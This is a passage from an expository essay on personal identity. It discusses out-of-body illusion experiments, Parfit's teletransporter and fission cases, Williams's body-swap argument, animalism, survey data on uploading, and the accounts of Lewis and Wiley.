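The timing of the touches mattered. Volunteers rated their agreement with the statement that they felt located behind the image of themselves, from −3 to +3, with 0 meaning "uncertain". The average was +2.1 when the two rods moved together and +0.5 when they alternated. Since the second average was still above 0, the view from behind may have produced some of the feeling by itself.

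To get evidence that did not depend on questionnaires, Ehrsson swung a hammer at the empty space below the cameras and measured the rise in the volunteers' skin conductance, a sign of emotional arousal. In a group of 12, it rose more after the rods had moved together than after they had alternated. Average anxiety was also higher, at 4.3 against 2.6 on a scale from 1 to 10. To check whether the volunteers had just learned to expect a touch whenever something approached the cameras, Ehrsson tested another 11 people. For comparison, he touched their real shoulders in full view, so that sight and touch still matched. The hammer again had more effect after the illusion.

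The groups were small, and several comparisons used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to reach statistical significance in the direction the researcher expects. But the ratings, skin responses and volunteers' spontaneous remarks ("I was sitting over there, behind myself") all support the same conclusion.

The other group reported the opposite shift. In *Video ergo sum*, Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007) also showed people a body in front of them, but stroked their backs while they watched matching strokes on that body's back. The participants felt as if the body was their own and located themselves too far forward, towards it. According to Scientific American's *The Lab Route to Out-of-Body Experiences*, someone else's body also produced the illusion, but an object that did not look like a body did not. Further checks indicated that the shift was not just a general bias in people's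 movements.

*Sliding perspectives* reports that researchers have found the forward drift with several kinds of measurement. In one, people walk to where they think they were standing. In another, they imagine dropping a ball and estimate how long it would take to land, which indicates how high up they feel they are.

Volunteers in both experiments could be looking at their own backs from two metres behind. Ehrsson's volunteers felt that they were where the cameras were, while Lenggenhager's felt drawn towards the body in front. So where people feel they are must depend on more than what they see, and the touches seem to make the difference. *The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion* compares the two methods and describes the results as different illusions. With Ehrsson's method, the centre of awareness seems to move behind the seen body, whereas with Lenggenhager's, people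 seem to see their own body and feel the touch at a distance.

Later experiments separated these feelings further. *The Sense of 1PP-Location Contributes to Shaping the Perceived Self-location* ("1PP" stands for "first-person perspective") found that walking movements made people feel that their body had left the place they were seeing from, while their sense of where they were seeing from did not change. This complicates Dennett's point-of-view answer. He reassures the man lost in a wood that he is at least here, in his own body, but people can feel that their body is somewhere other than the place they seem to see from.

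*Visual capture and the experience of having two bodies* (Heydrich, Dodds and colleagues, 2013) discusses heautoscopy, in which patients feel that they are duplicated and exist at two or more locations. This resembles what Dennett concluded on the way to Tulsa. But each patient has one body and one brain, in the same place, so the sensation can occur without the brain and body being apart.

Researchers have begun to identify what supports such illusions in the brain. In one illusion, people look down at a mannequin's body from where its head would be, feel strokes on their own torso that match the strokes they see, and come to feel that the mannequin's body is theirs. *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* links this illusion to networks in the premotor cortex, which helps to plan movements, and the parietal lobe. Similar networks are involved when people come to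 feel that a rubber hand is their own. This is evidence about how a brain works out which body is its own. It does not show that the self is in the parietal lobe, just as finding the part of a brain that keeps track of Paris would not show that Paris is there.

### Where the self seems to be and where it is

Ehrsson concludes that perceptual processes can fully determine the *sense* of being inside one's body. Nobody thinks his volunteers actually moved two metres backwards. If people were always where they seemed to be, the volunteers would have moved, so the point-of-view answer can't be right in that form.

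Defenders of the view that people are located at their point of view could restrict it to cases where brain and body are apart. The volunteers' brains and bodies were together in a chair, which gives us an independent reason to call their feeling of being elsewhere an illusion. In Dennett's story, his brain and body are hundreds of miles apart, and perhaps his point of view then determines where he is, even though it doesn't in ordinary cases. No experiment on intact volunteers can refute this restricted view.

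But the experiments do weaken Dennett's best evidence that he was not in the vat, which was that he couldn't think of himself as being there. A headset and two plastic rods can make someone feel they are somewhere else within minutes, so we should expect a brain in Houston that receives all its signals from a body in Tulsa to produce thoughts like "I am in Tulsa". It would do so whether the person was his brain, his body or both. Dennett comes close to this point when he remarks that the difficulty of thinking himself into the vat presumably has nothing to do with where his brain is.

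For practical purposes, it is enough to ask more specific questions, such as where someone would have to go to kill Dennett (the vat) or to shake his hand (Tulsa). If physicalism is true and there is no soul with its own location, it is hard to see what fact could be missing once all such questions have answers.

Under all the proposed answers, Ada is not in the laboratory on Monday night. If she is alive at home, her body, brain and point of view are there too. If the scan has destroyed her brain, the record left in the laboratory has no living body, working brain or point of view. So if the copy that wakes up on Tuesday after a destructive scan is Ada, she was nowhere between the scan and the copy's waking.

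## Is a perfect copy the same person as the original?

The case is easiest to judge when the scan destroys Ada and a single copy wakes up. Philosophers usually discuss it through Parfit's Teletransporter, which destroys a traveller on Earth while scanning him and builds an exact copy on Mars. In *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, Parfit imagines entering a cubicle and pressing a green button. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button, and he has the cut on his lip that Parfit got shaving that morning.

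Parfit is nervous beforehand, but at breakfast his wife grins and says she has often travelled this way and there is nothing wrong with her. Her example shouldn't reassure him much, since an exact copy of her would be just as healthy and confident.

Some readers think the machine is just the fastest way to travel. Others think that Parfit dies when he presses the button, and that the man on Mars, whom he calls his Replica, is someone else. Both groups can agree about what the machines do to every cell, but they disagree about what it takes for a person to go on existing.

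### Overlapping chains of memory and character

According to psychological theories of identity, a later person is you if your mental life continues in that person in the right way. This continuity can't consist of direct memory alone, as the example of the student, the lawyer and the forgetful old woman showed.

Parfit deals with this by defining two relations. *How Many of Us are There?*, by Tierney, Howard and colleagues, quotes his definitions. Psychological connectedness is "the holding of particular direct psychological connections". Such a connection holds when someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention, or keeps a belief, desire or character trait. Connectedness comes in degrees. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit calls it strong if the number of connections over any day is at least half the number that hold over every day in the lives of nearly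 all actual people. Psychological continuity is "the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness".

The difference matters because identity is transitive, meaning that it carries over along a chain, and strong connectedness is not. Each day of the old woman's life is strongly connected to the day before, but so many connections have lapsed over sixty years that she may have hardly any left with the student. Continuity is transitive, because chains can be joined end to end. If one chain runs from the student to the lawyer and another from the lawyer to the old woman, then together they make a chain from the student to the old woman. So continuity could be what makes all three the same person, and connectedness could not. (Continuity still needs a rule for branching, in which two later people are both continuous with one earlier person.)

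Similarity is not enough for a connection. If a woman exactly like Ada came into existence by sheer chance, none of her apparent memories would come from Ada's life. The later mental state has to depend on the earlier one, and psychological theories differ about which causes will do:

- The normal cause is the continued existence of the brain. If continuity must have this cause, Parfit's Replica is not Parfit, and Ada's copy is not Ada.
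- If any reliable cause will do, the Replica is Parfit as long as the machine works dependably.
- If any cause will do, the Replica is Parfit even if the machine usually fails and happened to work this time.

One argument for relaxing the requirement comes from artificial senses. Hauskeller (2012), in *My Brain, My Mind, and I*, describes how William Dobelle's team connected a video camera to the visual cortex of blind patients, who could then make out the outlines of objects. It would be pedantic to say that these patients cannot really see the furniture because the signals took an unusual route, and the argument is that the route should not matter for memory and character either. The comparison is limited because the patient exists before and after the operation and only the source of the signals changes, while it is disputed whether a person still exists after teletransportation.

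Defenders of psychological theories can also ask why the brain seems so important. Most people think they would go where their brain went, but not where their liver went. The obvious explanation is that the brain carries memory and character. If the brain matters only for that reason, anything else that carried them equally well should also preserve the person.

### The same brain or the same pattern?

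A rival theory, as Parfit states it, requires enough of a person's original brain to continue physically for it to remain the brain of a living person. On this view, the Replica is someone else. Physicalists need not accept this theory, because even if every thought is an event in some brain, one person's thoughts could occur in different brains.

The best argument that a perfect copy is a different person is that we treat copies of other objects this way. If someone burns a painting and a machine then makes an atom-for-atom duplicate, the owner has still lost the original painting. Hauskeller argues that a mind could likewise think, feel and remember exactly as the original does without being the original, just as two copies of a book can have the same design and contents and still be two books.

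Hauskeller also considers the obvious reply that the two books are copies of one novel, such as *Ulysses*, and the novel survives when one of them burns. If a mind is like the novel and a brain is like the paper, then Ada's mind survives the scan. Hauskeller answers that a novel needs a reader. Suppose two people are reading *Ulysses* at the same pace, so absorbed that neither thinks of anything else. The contents of their minds match, but they are still two people.

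Hauskeller quotes the philosopher Arnold Zuboff, who holds that the experience of being you, here and now, would be numerically the same wherever it occurred. Hauskeller replies that there would then be only one self, shared by everybody, and that nobody would need uploading because each of us would live on in everyone else.

The two readers show that matching mental contents are not enough to make one person. But psychological continuity also requires the later contents to come from the earlier ones. My thoughts about the novel do not come from yours, whereas everything the copy remembers comes from Ada. The example is therefore evidence against the idea that a person is only a pattern, but a person could still be a pattern with the right history.

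### Animals and transplants

Animalists hold that Ada is a human animal and that the scan killed her. If the copy has a living body, that body is a new animal with misleading memories. If the copy runs on a computer, it isn't an animal.

Animalists usually argue by counting thinkers. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it has a healthy brain, so presumably it can think. If you were something other than this animal, there would be two thinkers in your chair with exactly the same thoughts, and you couldn't tell which one you were. It is simpler to suppose that you are the animal.

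Opponents of animalism can use this argument against it. The chair also contains a head and a brain, and if the animal thinks because its brain works, perhaps the brain thinks too. Madden discusses this "thinking parts" problem in *Personal Identity and the Self*. An animalist may reply that animals think using their brains, but the brains themselves don't think, just as mouths don't have lunch when people use them to eat. This won't settle the matter for someone who already suspects that we are brains.

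The best-known objection concerns transplants. If surgeons move your brain into another head, you seem to go with it, while the animal seems to stay behind with an empty skull. If so, you and the animal can be separated, which means you were never the same thing.

Some animalists accept that you would stay behind if your brain were transplanted. On their view, the operation gives somebody else a new organ, and the patient who wakes up is wrong about who he is. That is hard to believe, though easier for those who think a purely selfish person could care about someone else who inherits his mental life. Other animalists deny that the animal stays behind, because the whole brain includes the brainstem, which controls breathing and keeps the organism working as a unit. The removed brain might therefore be the animal itself, reduced to its smallest possible size.

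This second reply seems to fail if surgeons move only the cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, because the body left behind could go on breathing. Hermida (2023), in *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism*, argues that the person and the animal do not separate even here, given what would actually happen biologically. Hermida does think the cases call for a correction requiring the animal that persists to be at least minimally sentient.

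The transplant objection doesn't show that the copy is Ada, because a transplant moves living tissue and a scan moves only information. Someone persuaded by the objection might give up animalism for the view that we are brains, but would still have to say that Ada is dead.

### Could it be a further fact?

Parfit calls all the views so far Reductionist because, on each, a person's identity over time just consists in other facts about bodies, brains or mental states. On the further-fact view, identity consists in something more, which might be the continued existence of a soul or of a physical entity that physicists have not yet recognised. Some defenders of this view reject any such separate entity and hold only that being the same person is an additional fact.

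On this view, we can't tell from the scan, or from anything else we know about Tuesday's copy, whether it is Ada. Her soul might or might not have gone to the copy, which would remember lying down in the scanner either way.

The view is attractive because "will that be me?" seems to have a definite answer even when you know every other fact. Parfit thinks this feeling is misleading. In *Divided Minds and the Nature of Persons*, he imagines a club that stops meeting. Years later, several people start a club with the same name and rules. Once we know who met, when and under what rules, there may be nothing left to find out about whether it is the same club. Anyone who insisted there must be a hidden answer would have misunderstood what clubs are. Someone who believes that personal identity involves a further fact has to explain why people differ from clubs in this respect.

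If people had souls, the copy and the original would be different people, but Parfit says there is little evidence for souls and some against. Part of the evidence against them comes from patients whose surgeons cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to control severe epilepsy. In Parfit's simplified version of the tests, a patient looks at a screen that is red on one side and blue on the other. When asked for the only colour he can see, he writes "Red" with one hand and "Blue" with the other. He seems to have two streams of experience, neither of which includes the other.

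Those who believe in souls usually say that your experiences at any moment belong together because one subject has them all. But if this patient is one person, he has both the red experience and the blue one, even though they do not belong together. The believer would have to say that one person contains two subjects, and then it is less clear why anyone should believe in such subjects. Parfit does not claim that this refutes the believer's view. The argument also does not affect the version of the further-fact view that involves no separate entity, since that version need not explain the unity of experience in this way.

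### One procedure, two descriptions

Both sides worry about Bernard Williams's essay "The Self and the Future" (1970) because they appeal to what we would say about imagined cases. The exchange of characters and the threat of torture mentioned earlier both come from that essay.

In the first description, the experimenter tells two people, A and B, before the exchange that he will torture one of the two resulting people. A, thinking only of himself, asks him to torture whoever ends up in A's current body. Afterwards, the person in B's old body remembers making this request and is relieved that the experimenter granted it. A and B appear to have swapped bodies, and Williams remarks that identifying yourself with your memories seems to be the only rational course.

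In the second description, somebody tells you that he will torture you tomorrow, and then adds further details, one at a time:

1. You will have forgotten this announcement by then.
2. You will have forgotten everything else that you can now remember.
3. You will have a different set of apparent memories.
4. These will exactly fit the past of another living person.
5. That person will receive your memories, and a reward.

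None of this gives you a reason to stop being afraid, and some of it makes things worse. Yet by the end you have heard the original exchange described from A's point of view. If you are right to be afraid, then A stays in his own body and his selfish request was a terrible mistake.

Ninan (2021), in *Williams on the Self and the Future*, reports that Carol Rovane and Tamar Szabó Gendler ask whether judgements about such cases can be trusted, while Theodore Sider suggests that there may be no fact about whether identity follows the mind or the body. Ninan argues that all three wrongly accept Williams's claim that the second description supports the view that people stay with their bodies.

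His evidence is a third description of the same procedure. Again someone tells you that he will torture you tomorrow. During the night, the procedure will leave your memories and character intact, but you will wake up in an unfamiliar body with an unfamiliar brain. The person who now has that body will wake up in yours and receive a reward. Fear still seems the right reaction, even though this time you have imagined leaving your body.

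Ninan describes the consequence as a conflict with a principle he calls Supervenience, on which two possible situations that are exactly alike in bodily, brain and psychological continuity must also be alike in who is the same person as whom. The second and third descriptions involve the same continuities, but you end up in the A-body in one and the B-body in the other. If both are possible, Supervenience is false, and so is every theory on which identity depends only on those continuities. Imagining the case from the inside would then support what Ninan calls the simple view, a close relative of the further-fact view.

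Ninan claims only that these first-person judgements point towards the simple view, not that the view is true. He thinks the third-person description still points towards psychological continuity. A critic may object that the third description assumes that the person in the strange body is you. Ninan replies that philosophers often argue for possibilities this way. To show that Nixon might have lost an election, we ask people to imagine him losing it, and we don't first have to prove that the loser is Nixon. If the story makes sense, that is some evidence that it could happen.

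Being able to imagine waking up as the copy may not be much evidence that you would survive as the copy. Most people can imagine losing the Battle of Waterloo as Napoleon, seeing the field from his saddle, but few conclude that they could have been Napoleon. Imagining yourself in a scene is easy, perhaps too easy to show what you could survive.

### What people say when asked

The philosophers Shaun Nichols and Michael Bruno tested whether other people share the reactions Williams described. Tierney and colleagues, who include Nichols, summarise the results. When asked what is required for some future person to be the same person as them, over 70 per cent of participants mentioned psychological factors such as memory or personality. Over 80 per cent rejected the statement that a future person could be them without any of their memories.

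The researchers also asked participants to imagine an operation that would permanently eliminate their thoughts, memories and personality traits, followed by a series of painful injections. Participants overwhelmingly agreed with the sentence "you will feel the pain". So people seem to give conflicting answers, depending on the question. But the wording may have encouraged this answer, since a sentence about what "you" will feel suggests that you will still exist. The test also left out the other half of Williams's procedure, in which your memories are transferred to someone else.

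*Folk concepts of person and identity*, a reply to Nichols and Bruno, presents further evidence that most people do not treat psychological continuity as necessary for identity. It also questions whether experiments on people's intuitions can separate numerical from qualitative identity. For example, someone who says that a patient without memories "wouldn't be me" may mean only that the patient would be very different.

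Tierney and colleagues tried a less direct method. They had participants read that a person's core identity either changes a great deal around the time of leaving college or stays much the same. In one experiment, with 182 people, participants then imagined that they had cheated in an exam. Those who had read that people change a lot thought they deserved less punishment for cheating a year ago, but not for cheating a week ago. In another, 132 people said how anxious they would be about a coming root canal treatment. What they had read about change made no significant difference. (The absence of a detectable effect in a group of that size is weak evidence that there is none.)

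Tierney and colleagues suggest an explanation based on memory. People store facts about their own character separately from their memories of particular events. When you remember falling off a bicycle at seven, you place yourself in the scene without checking whether you still have that child's traits. Imagining the future seems to use some of the same mental processes, so you can picture yourself in pain tomorrow without considering what will be left of your personality. If this is right, it explains the fear in Williams's second description. It would also explain why Ninan's third description is easy to follow, because you could imagine yourself in either body equally easily. Both reactions would then be poor guides to where you would be.

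Philosophers have had more practice with these questions, and they also disagree. The 2020 PhilPapers Survey invited 7,685 philosophers, and 1,785 completed it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) put a similar question to people who work on preserving the dead or dying in the hope of reviving them later: would an optimal whole brain emulation be revival and allow experience to continue? The table includes respondents who only leaned towards an answer.

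| Case | Respondents | Survival | Not survival | Other or unsure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teletransporter using new matter | About 1,575 philosophers | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% |
| Digital emulation replaces the brain | About 1,015 philosophers | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% |
| Emulation of a preserved brain | 22 biostasis practitioners | 73% | 23% | 5% |

Philosophers' general theories of identity do not determine their answers about particular cases. In the same survey, 705 respondents accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, against 308 for a biological view and 240 for a further-fact view. Only 555 said that people survive teletransportation, so at least 150 of those who favoured a psychological view must have given another answer or none. Some of them probably think that psychological continuity preserves identity only when it has its normal cause.

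The lower figure for uploading is harder to interpret because philosophers might answer "death" for two very different reasons. They might think the emulation would be a conscious person but not the original, or that it would not be conscious at all. The uploading question also went to fewer people, many of whom had volunteered to answer extra questions.

The practitioners were far more confident. Thirteen of the 22 mostly or fully expected emulation to be revival, and four mostly or fully expected it not to be. But this group is small and not neutral. McKenzie and colleagues recruited from their own networks and the speakers at a biostasis conference, and 24 of the 46 people they invited did not reply. They acknowledge that people who choose this work, and may depend on it for income, are likely to be optimistic. They also cite a survey of cryonicists, people interested in having their bodies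 frozen after death, in which only about half thought an emulation would be them in the ways that matter.

These numbers show that neither verdict is so obvious that only a confused person could reject it. They are also a reason not to begin an argument with "we would all say". They don't show which verdict is correct, since a majority could be mistaken, and people could split evenly between a good argument and a bad one.

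### Are the cases too strange to tell us anything?

Some philosophers reject this whole argument because they think the stories remove the ordinary facts on which our concept of a person depends. "Same person" may be like "north", which works almost everywhere but gives no direction at the North Pole. Parfit quotes W. V. Quine's version of the objection, that in unprecedented circumstances words may have no logical force beyond what our past needs have given them. *On Scepticism About Personal Identity Thought Experiments* reports a related complaint, that applying our concepts to such remote situations is like throwing darts in the dark. It adds that many philosophers think judgements about identity are especially prone to bias.

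Williams's second description gives us good reason to doubt our shared judgment that A and B have swapped bodies. This is a serious objection to any argument that relies on that judgment to conclude that identity is psychological continuity.

Parfit instead uses the cases to find out what people believe. He replies that the objection might be justified if we had little reaction to the cases. But most people react strongly, and the beliefs they express are about themselves, not words. These beliefs also apply to their ordinary lives. One is the expectation of a definite yes or no, which Parfit thinks would be justified only if people were something like souls. People need only report honestly what they think to reveal this belief. Rejecting it relies on argument and on evidence from outside the imagined cases, so Quine's doubt about words does not apply.

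If reactions change with the wording, a story may create beliefs instead of revealing them. This is a fair worry about the belief that we go with our memories, or that we stay with our bodies. But the assumption that interests Parfit does not change with the wording. In every description of Williams's exchange, readers expect a definite answer to the question of who will be hurt. Many philosophers seem to expect one too. In McKenzie and colleagues' figures for the teletransporter question, 10.1 per cent of philosophers were undecided, and only 7.5 per cent said there was no fact of the matter.

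## What if the original and the copy both live?

The copy's claim to be Ada looks much weaker if she survives the scan than if the scan destroys her, because the copy is then no longer the only person who could be her. In Parfit's version, the Branch-Line Case, a new scanner records his cells without destroying them, so he can meet his Replica.

If Parfit survives and talks to his Replica, few people would say that the Replica is Parfit. In *A Response*, Parfit remarks that this case can lead us to think that the Replica in ordinary teletransportation is someone else too. The machine builds the Replica in the same way in both cases, so it seems that if he isn't Parfit in one, he isn't Parfit in the other. This reasoning assumes that whether the Replica is Parfit can't depend on whether anyone else is alive, which is false according to several theories.

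In the Branch-Line Case, the man who was scanned also still has his old body and brain, which is an obvious reason to favour him. Philosophers often prefer a case where neither candidate has this advantage.

### Half a brain each

The case grew out of the split-brain operations, which Parfit says drew him into philosophy. Zuboff (1990), in *One Self*, quotes the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux describing the findings. An experimenter flashes the word "spoon" on the left of a patient's field of view, so that only the right half of the brain receives it. The left half normally controls speech, so the patient says he saw nothing. But his left hand, which the right half controls, can pick out a spoon by touch from several hidden objects. If the experimenter asks what he is holding, he typically says he doesn't know.

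Some people deny that these patients have two streams of consciousness, arguing that the right half of the brain works without consciousness. Parfit replies that patients who have lost the left half respond in much the same way as the right half does in these tests, and nobody thinks those patients are automata. This is good evidence that the right half can support consciousness by itself, but weaker evidence that it does so while the left half is also working.

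The philosopher David Wiggins extended these cases in 1967 by imagining that surgeons move the two halves of a brain into different bodies. In Parfit's version, which *What Matters in Survival* quotes, his body is fatally injured, and so are the brains of his two brothers. Surgeons put half of his brain into each brother's body. Both people who wake up, Lefty and Righty, believe they are Parfit, seem to remember his life, and have his character.

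Many people have survived strokes that disabled one half of their brain. So if the surgeons had moved only the left half and destroyed the right, it seems that Parfit would have survived as Lefty. The same reasoning applies to Righty. Parts of the operation may never be possible, but Parfit thinks we can't dismiss the case, because its strangest feature, the division of one stream of consciousness into two, has already happened.

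### Why they can't both be the original

Suppose the original survives as both.

1. The original is Lefty.
2. The original is Righty.
3. Identity works in both directions, so from 1, Lefty is the original.
4. Identity also carries over along a chain, so from 3 and 2, Lefty is Righty.
5. But Lefty and Righty are two people.

Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The same argument applies to Ada, with the woman at home in place of Lefty and the copy in place of Righty.

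Giving up only one of the first two claims would avoid the contradiction, but nothing about Lefty makes him a better candidate than Righty to be the original person. A believer in souls could say that the original's soul went to one of them. The philosopher Roderick Chisholm insisted that "Will I be Lefty?" must have a definite answer even if none of our normal criteria can settle it. But nobody could ever find out the answer, as with Ada's copy.

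Another possible view is that there is still only one person, who now has two bodies and a divided mind. This is not absurd just after the operation, but it becomes hard to believe once Lefty and Righty have lived apart for years. *What Matters in Survival* imagines a duel in which one of them dies, and asks whether this would be a murder or half a suicide.

### Survival that depends on somebody else

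Many defenders of psychological theories say that the original is neither Lefty nor Righty. On their view, a later person is you only if he is psychologically continuous with you and nobody else is. This no-branching clause removes the contradiction, but it means that the original doesn't survive the operation but would have if half of it had failed.

The clause makes your survival depend on what happens to someone else. If a surgeon next door drops the right half of the brain, the patient who received the left half is the original. If she transplants it successfully, he is a new person with misleading memories, even though he could otherwise be the same in both cases, down to the last cell.

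The result is worse for Ada. Suppose continuity can have any reliable cause, so that the copy counts as a branch. Ada goes home on Monday, and the laboratory wakes the copy at noon on Tuesday. The woman in Ada's kitchen is then no longer Ada, although nothing in the kitchen has changed. If the laboratory had lost the record, she would still be Ada. A theorist can avoid this by requiring continuity to have its normal cause, the continued existence of the brain, because the copy then doesn't count as a branch. This requirement doesn't help with Lefty and Righty, because each has part of the original brain.

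Facts about one person can depend on what happens to another. A woman becomes a widow when her husband dies abroad, even if she hasn't heard the news. But this only changes how she is related to him. It is harder to accept that she could cease to exist because of something that happened only to someone else.

In Robert Nozick's closest continuer theory (1981), a later person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. Whether he is you can therefore depend on whether someone else exists. The theory leaves open how much weight to give to body, brain, memory and character. Nozick thought we judge the identity of other things the same way. If sailors gradually replace every plank of a ship and someone builds a second ship from the old planks, the original may be whichever ship continues it more closely. Without the second ship, nobody would doubt that the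 repaired one was the original.

On this view, the natural conclusion is that the woman at home is Ada, because she has Ada's body and brain as well as her memories and so is the closest continuer. Lefty and Righty are equally close, so neither is the original, though Nozick did not think such a tie would be as bad as death.

The theory's conclusion about the copy is less intuitive. If the scan had destroyed Ada, the copy might have been close enough to be her. So when the copy wakes up and wonders whether she is Ada, she has to find out whether the original survived, because she can't tell from her own brain, her memories or the machine that made her. Slors (2004), in *The Closest Continuer View Revisited*, notes that the theory may seem to turn "person" into a merely practical notion. He defends it as a real theory of what people are, and thinks it solves a problem that no theory can solve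 by looking only at a person's internal features.

### Is uniqueness worth anything?

Parfit agrees that the original in the double transplant is best described as neither Lefty nor Righty, but he thinks this shouldn't trouble the original, because identity is not what matters in survival.

His argument depends on what identity adds to continuity. Call psychological connectedness and continuity, with the right kind of cause, relation R. If a no-branching clause is correct, then as *What Matters in Survival* puts it, personal identity is R + U, where U is uniqueness, the fact that R holds between you and only one later person. The argument can then go as follows:

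1. If only the left half of the brain survived, the original would have everything that matters in survival, through his relation to Lefty.
2. His relation to Lefty is just the same when the right half survives too.
3. So when he divides, his relation to Lefty still contains everything that matters.
4. But he is not Lefty.
5. So what matters is not identity.

Uniqueness might still be worth something. *What Matters in Survival* considers whether R without uniqueness is worthless, slightly less valuable, equally valuable or slightly more valuable. The argument only has to rule out the first possibility. In *Lewis, Perry, and What Matters* (1976), Parfit grants that multiplication might seem to bring "too much" and threaten a person's integrity. He says that being married twice may not be quite as good as being married once, but that it would be absurd to say it amounts to remaining single.

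An opponent should question the second premise, which assumes that the importance of your relation to Lefty depends only on what that relation is like in itself. Some things matter partly because they are unique. A letter from a friend means less if you learn that he sent the same one to forty people. This example supports the claim that uniqueness has some value, but it doesn't support the claim that division is as bad as death, since you would still have a letter.

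Identity and R also differ in ordinary life. Identity is all or nothing, but the connectedness that is part of R weakens as memories fade and plans change. Parfit infers that if R is what matters, it can't be irrational to care less about your distant future self because you are less strongly connected to that self.

### Telling the dying original not to worry

Parfit tests his conclusion by adding a detail to the Branch-Line Case. While he is talking to his Replica, he learns that he is about to die. The Replica tells him not to worry and promises to look after his children and write the book he has planned. Friends and relatives may never notice that the Replica has taken his place.

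Parfit's theory implies that his prospect is "about as good as ordinary survival", but he admits he would struggle to accept this. The more natural view is that what matters is whether he himself will be alive, and that having a Replica is only some consolation.

The dying man has one reason for doubt that does not depend on identity. The Replica continues Parfit as he was at the moment of the scan, without anything the man on Earth has thought or felt since. If the scan was an hour ago, this may not matter much. Someone who takes a drug that erases the last hour's memories loses about as much, and we don't think of such a drug as fatal. But if the two have lived apart for ten years, the Replica continues the dying man's life from where it was ten years ago and has none of his memories since then.

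Shortening the overlap still leaves most people uncomfortable. They point out that the person who takes the drug wakes up afterwards, whereas the dying man does not. This is true on most views, but it doesn't explain why the difference matters, which is Parfit's question. He suspects that people imagine a further fact, which the dying man will lose and the Replica cannot supply.

If there is no such fact, Parfit concludes, ordinary survival is no better than being destroyed and replicated, because what we fear losing when we die was never there. He says that if he fully believed this, he would care about his own pain tomorrow only as he would care about a Replica's. Reconvincing himself of the arguments "stuns" his concern for a while, but the old belief returns when he forgets them.

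Parfit describes a consequence for punishment that is also hard to accept. Suppose he committed a serious crime before the scan, and the police catch the Replica, whom he calls Backup. The judge says that Backup's psychological connections to Parfit are enough to make Backup guilty. Backup protests that he can't deserve punishment for something Parfit did before he existed. Most people would agree with Backup. But if being the same person just consists in having such connections with their normal cause, Backup lacks only the normal cause, and Parfit doubts that people think this is why Backup is innocent. If guilt requires a further fact, beyond the connections and their cause, and there is no such fact, then nobody ever deserves to be punished.

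A critic can reverse this argument and say that people do deserve blame, so something must be wrong with the theory. A less drastic reply is that the normal cause may matter for guilt even if it doesn't matter for survival. Backup's brain never took part in the crime, and that may be relevant to its guilt.

### Were there two people all along?

The philosopher David Lewis agreed that relation R matters, but thought that identity could matter as well. *Survival and Identity*, a guide to his paper of the same name, explains how. Lewis treated a person as extended in time, as a road is extended in space, and made up of brief parts called person-stages. Ada at breakfast is one stage and Ada at lunch is another. For Lewis, a person is a collection of stages that are all linked to one another by relation R, and the collection includes every stage linked to all of them.

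In the double transplant, two collections fit this definition. Both contain all the stages before the operation, but one continues with Lefty's later stages and the other with Righty's. R does not link Lefty's later stages to Righty's, so no person includes both. There were therefore two people from the start, and they shared their stages until the operation. Gilmore, in *Homunculi are people too!*, compares them to roads that share their first stretch and then fork. The contradiction doesn't arise, because "the original" did not name just one person.

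It sounds wrong to say that two people were lying on the operating table. *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999) calls this the problem of overpopulation and explains Lewis's answer, which is that we don't always count by identity. We can count by identity at a time instead, where two people are identical at a time if they have the same stage at that time. Counted this way, there is one person before the operation and two after it. We usually count roads the same way. Someone who walks across a stretch shared by two numbered routes has crossed one road.

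The true number of people still depends on the future. If the right half of the brain had died on the way to its new body, only one person would have been on the table. Parfit compares this to claiming that East and West Germany were different nations even before 1945. Baber (2024) offers a way to keep the ordinary count of one person before division and two afterwards, each of whom "was" that person. On this account, however, there is no answer to how many people there were all along.

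Parfit's main objection in 1976 was that Lewis hadn't shown that identity matters. Suppose Lefty dies soon after the operation and Righty lives for many years. Lefty's stage before the operation is linked by R to Righty's stages years later. If R is what matters in survival, Lefty has what matters. But those later stages belong to Righty, and Parfit asks, "isn't this the wrong person?" Lewis had shown that any two stages linked by R both belong to some one person. To show that identity matters, he also needed every stage linked by R to one of Lefty's stages to belong to Lefty, which is false on his own account.

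Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, replied that Lefty couldn't have wanted his own survival in particular. Before the operation, one shared stage does the thinking for both people, so it can't have one wish on Lefty's behalf and another on Righty's. They can only have a plural wish, which could be either "let at least one of us survive" or "let all of us survive". Righty's long life satisfies the weaker wish for both of them. If they had the stronger wish, Righty wouldn't get what he wanted either, although he clearly has what matters in survival.

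Lewis supports this with an example from a book by Justin Leiber, a kind of insurance in which technicians record your mind from time to time. If you die in an accident, they play the latest recording into the blank brain of a fresh body. He says that if this insurance would more or less satisfy you, or if you would object only to the new body, your desire to survive is mainly a desire for at least one of the people sharing your present stage to live on.

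Lewis admits that wanting at least one of two people to live, without minding which, is not quite the ordinary desire to survive. Someone who wants this is close to Parfit's view. But Lewis's account helps to explain why the dying man in the Branch-Line Case is hard to console. After the scan, he and the Replica no longer share their thoughts, so he can want his own survival in particular, and the Replica's long life won't satisfy that wish.

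### Both of them were Ada

On another view, called branching identity, the woman at home and the copy are equally continuations of Ada. Wiley (2023) defends this view in *Nondestructive Mind Uploading and the Stream of Consciousness* and names Michael Cerullo among its earlier defenders. Wiley compares uploading to a cell dividing into two, neither of which is the original or the copy.

Wiley thinks the usual argument that the copy isn't you is circular. People say that you wouldn't find yourself looking out of the copy's eyes, because you would still be in your old body. But the copy will also remember going into the scanner, and will then find herself somewhere new. Calling only the original "you" assumes what the argument is supposed to prove.

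He also rejects the idea that an unbroken stream of consciousness ties Ada to her old body. Some patients have recovered after their body temperature fell below 14°C, although neurons stop working at about 21°C. Wiley infers that one of these patients had no neural activity for an hour, yet everyone treats her as the same person. If he is right, a stream of consciousness can stop without the person being lost, which removes one reason for favouring Ada's old body. Someone who thinks identity depends on the brain itself can still point out that the patient's brain was there throughout.

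To avoid the contradiction, Wiley treats personal identity as a relation that runs only from a later person to an earlier one. The copy was Ada, and so was the woman at home. We can't reverse either statement to derive that the copy is the woman at home, so the third step of the argument fails.

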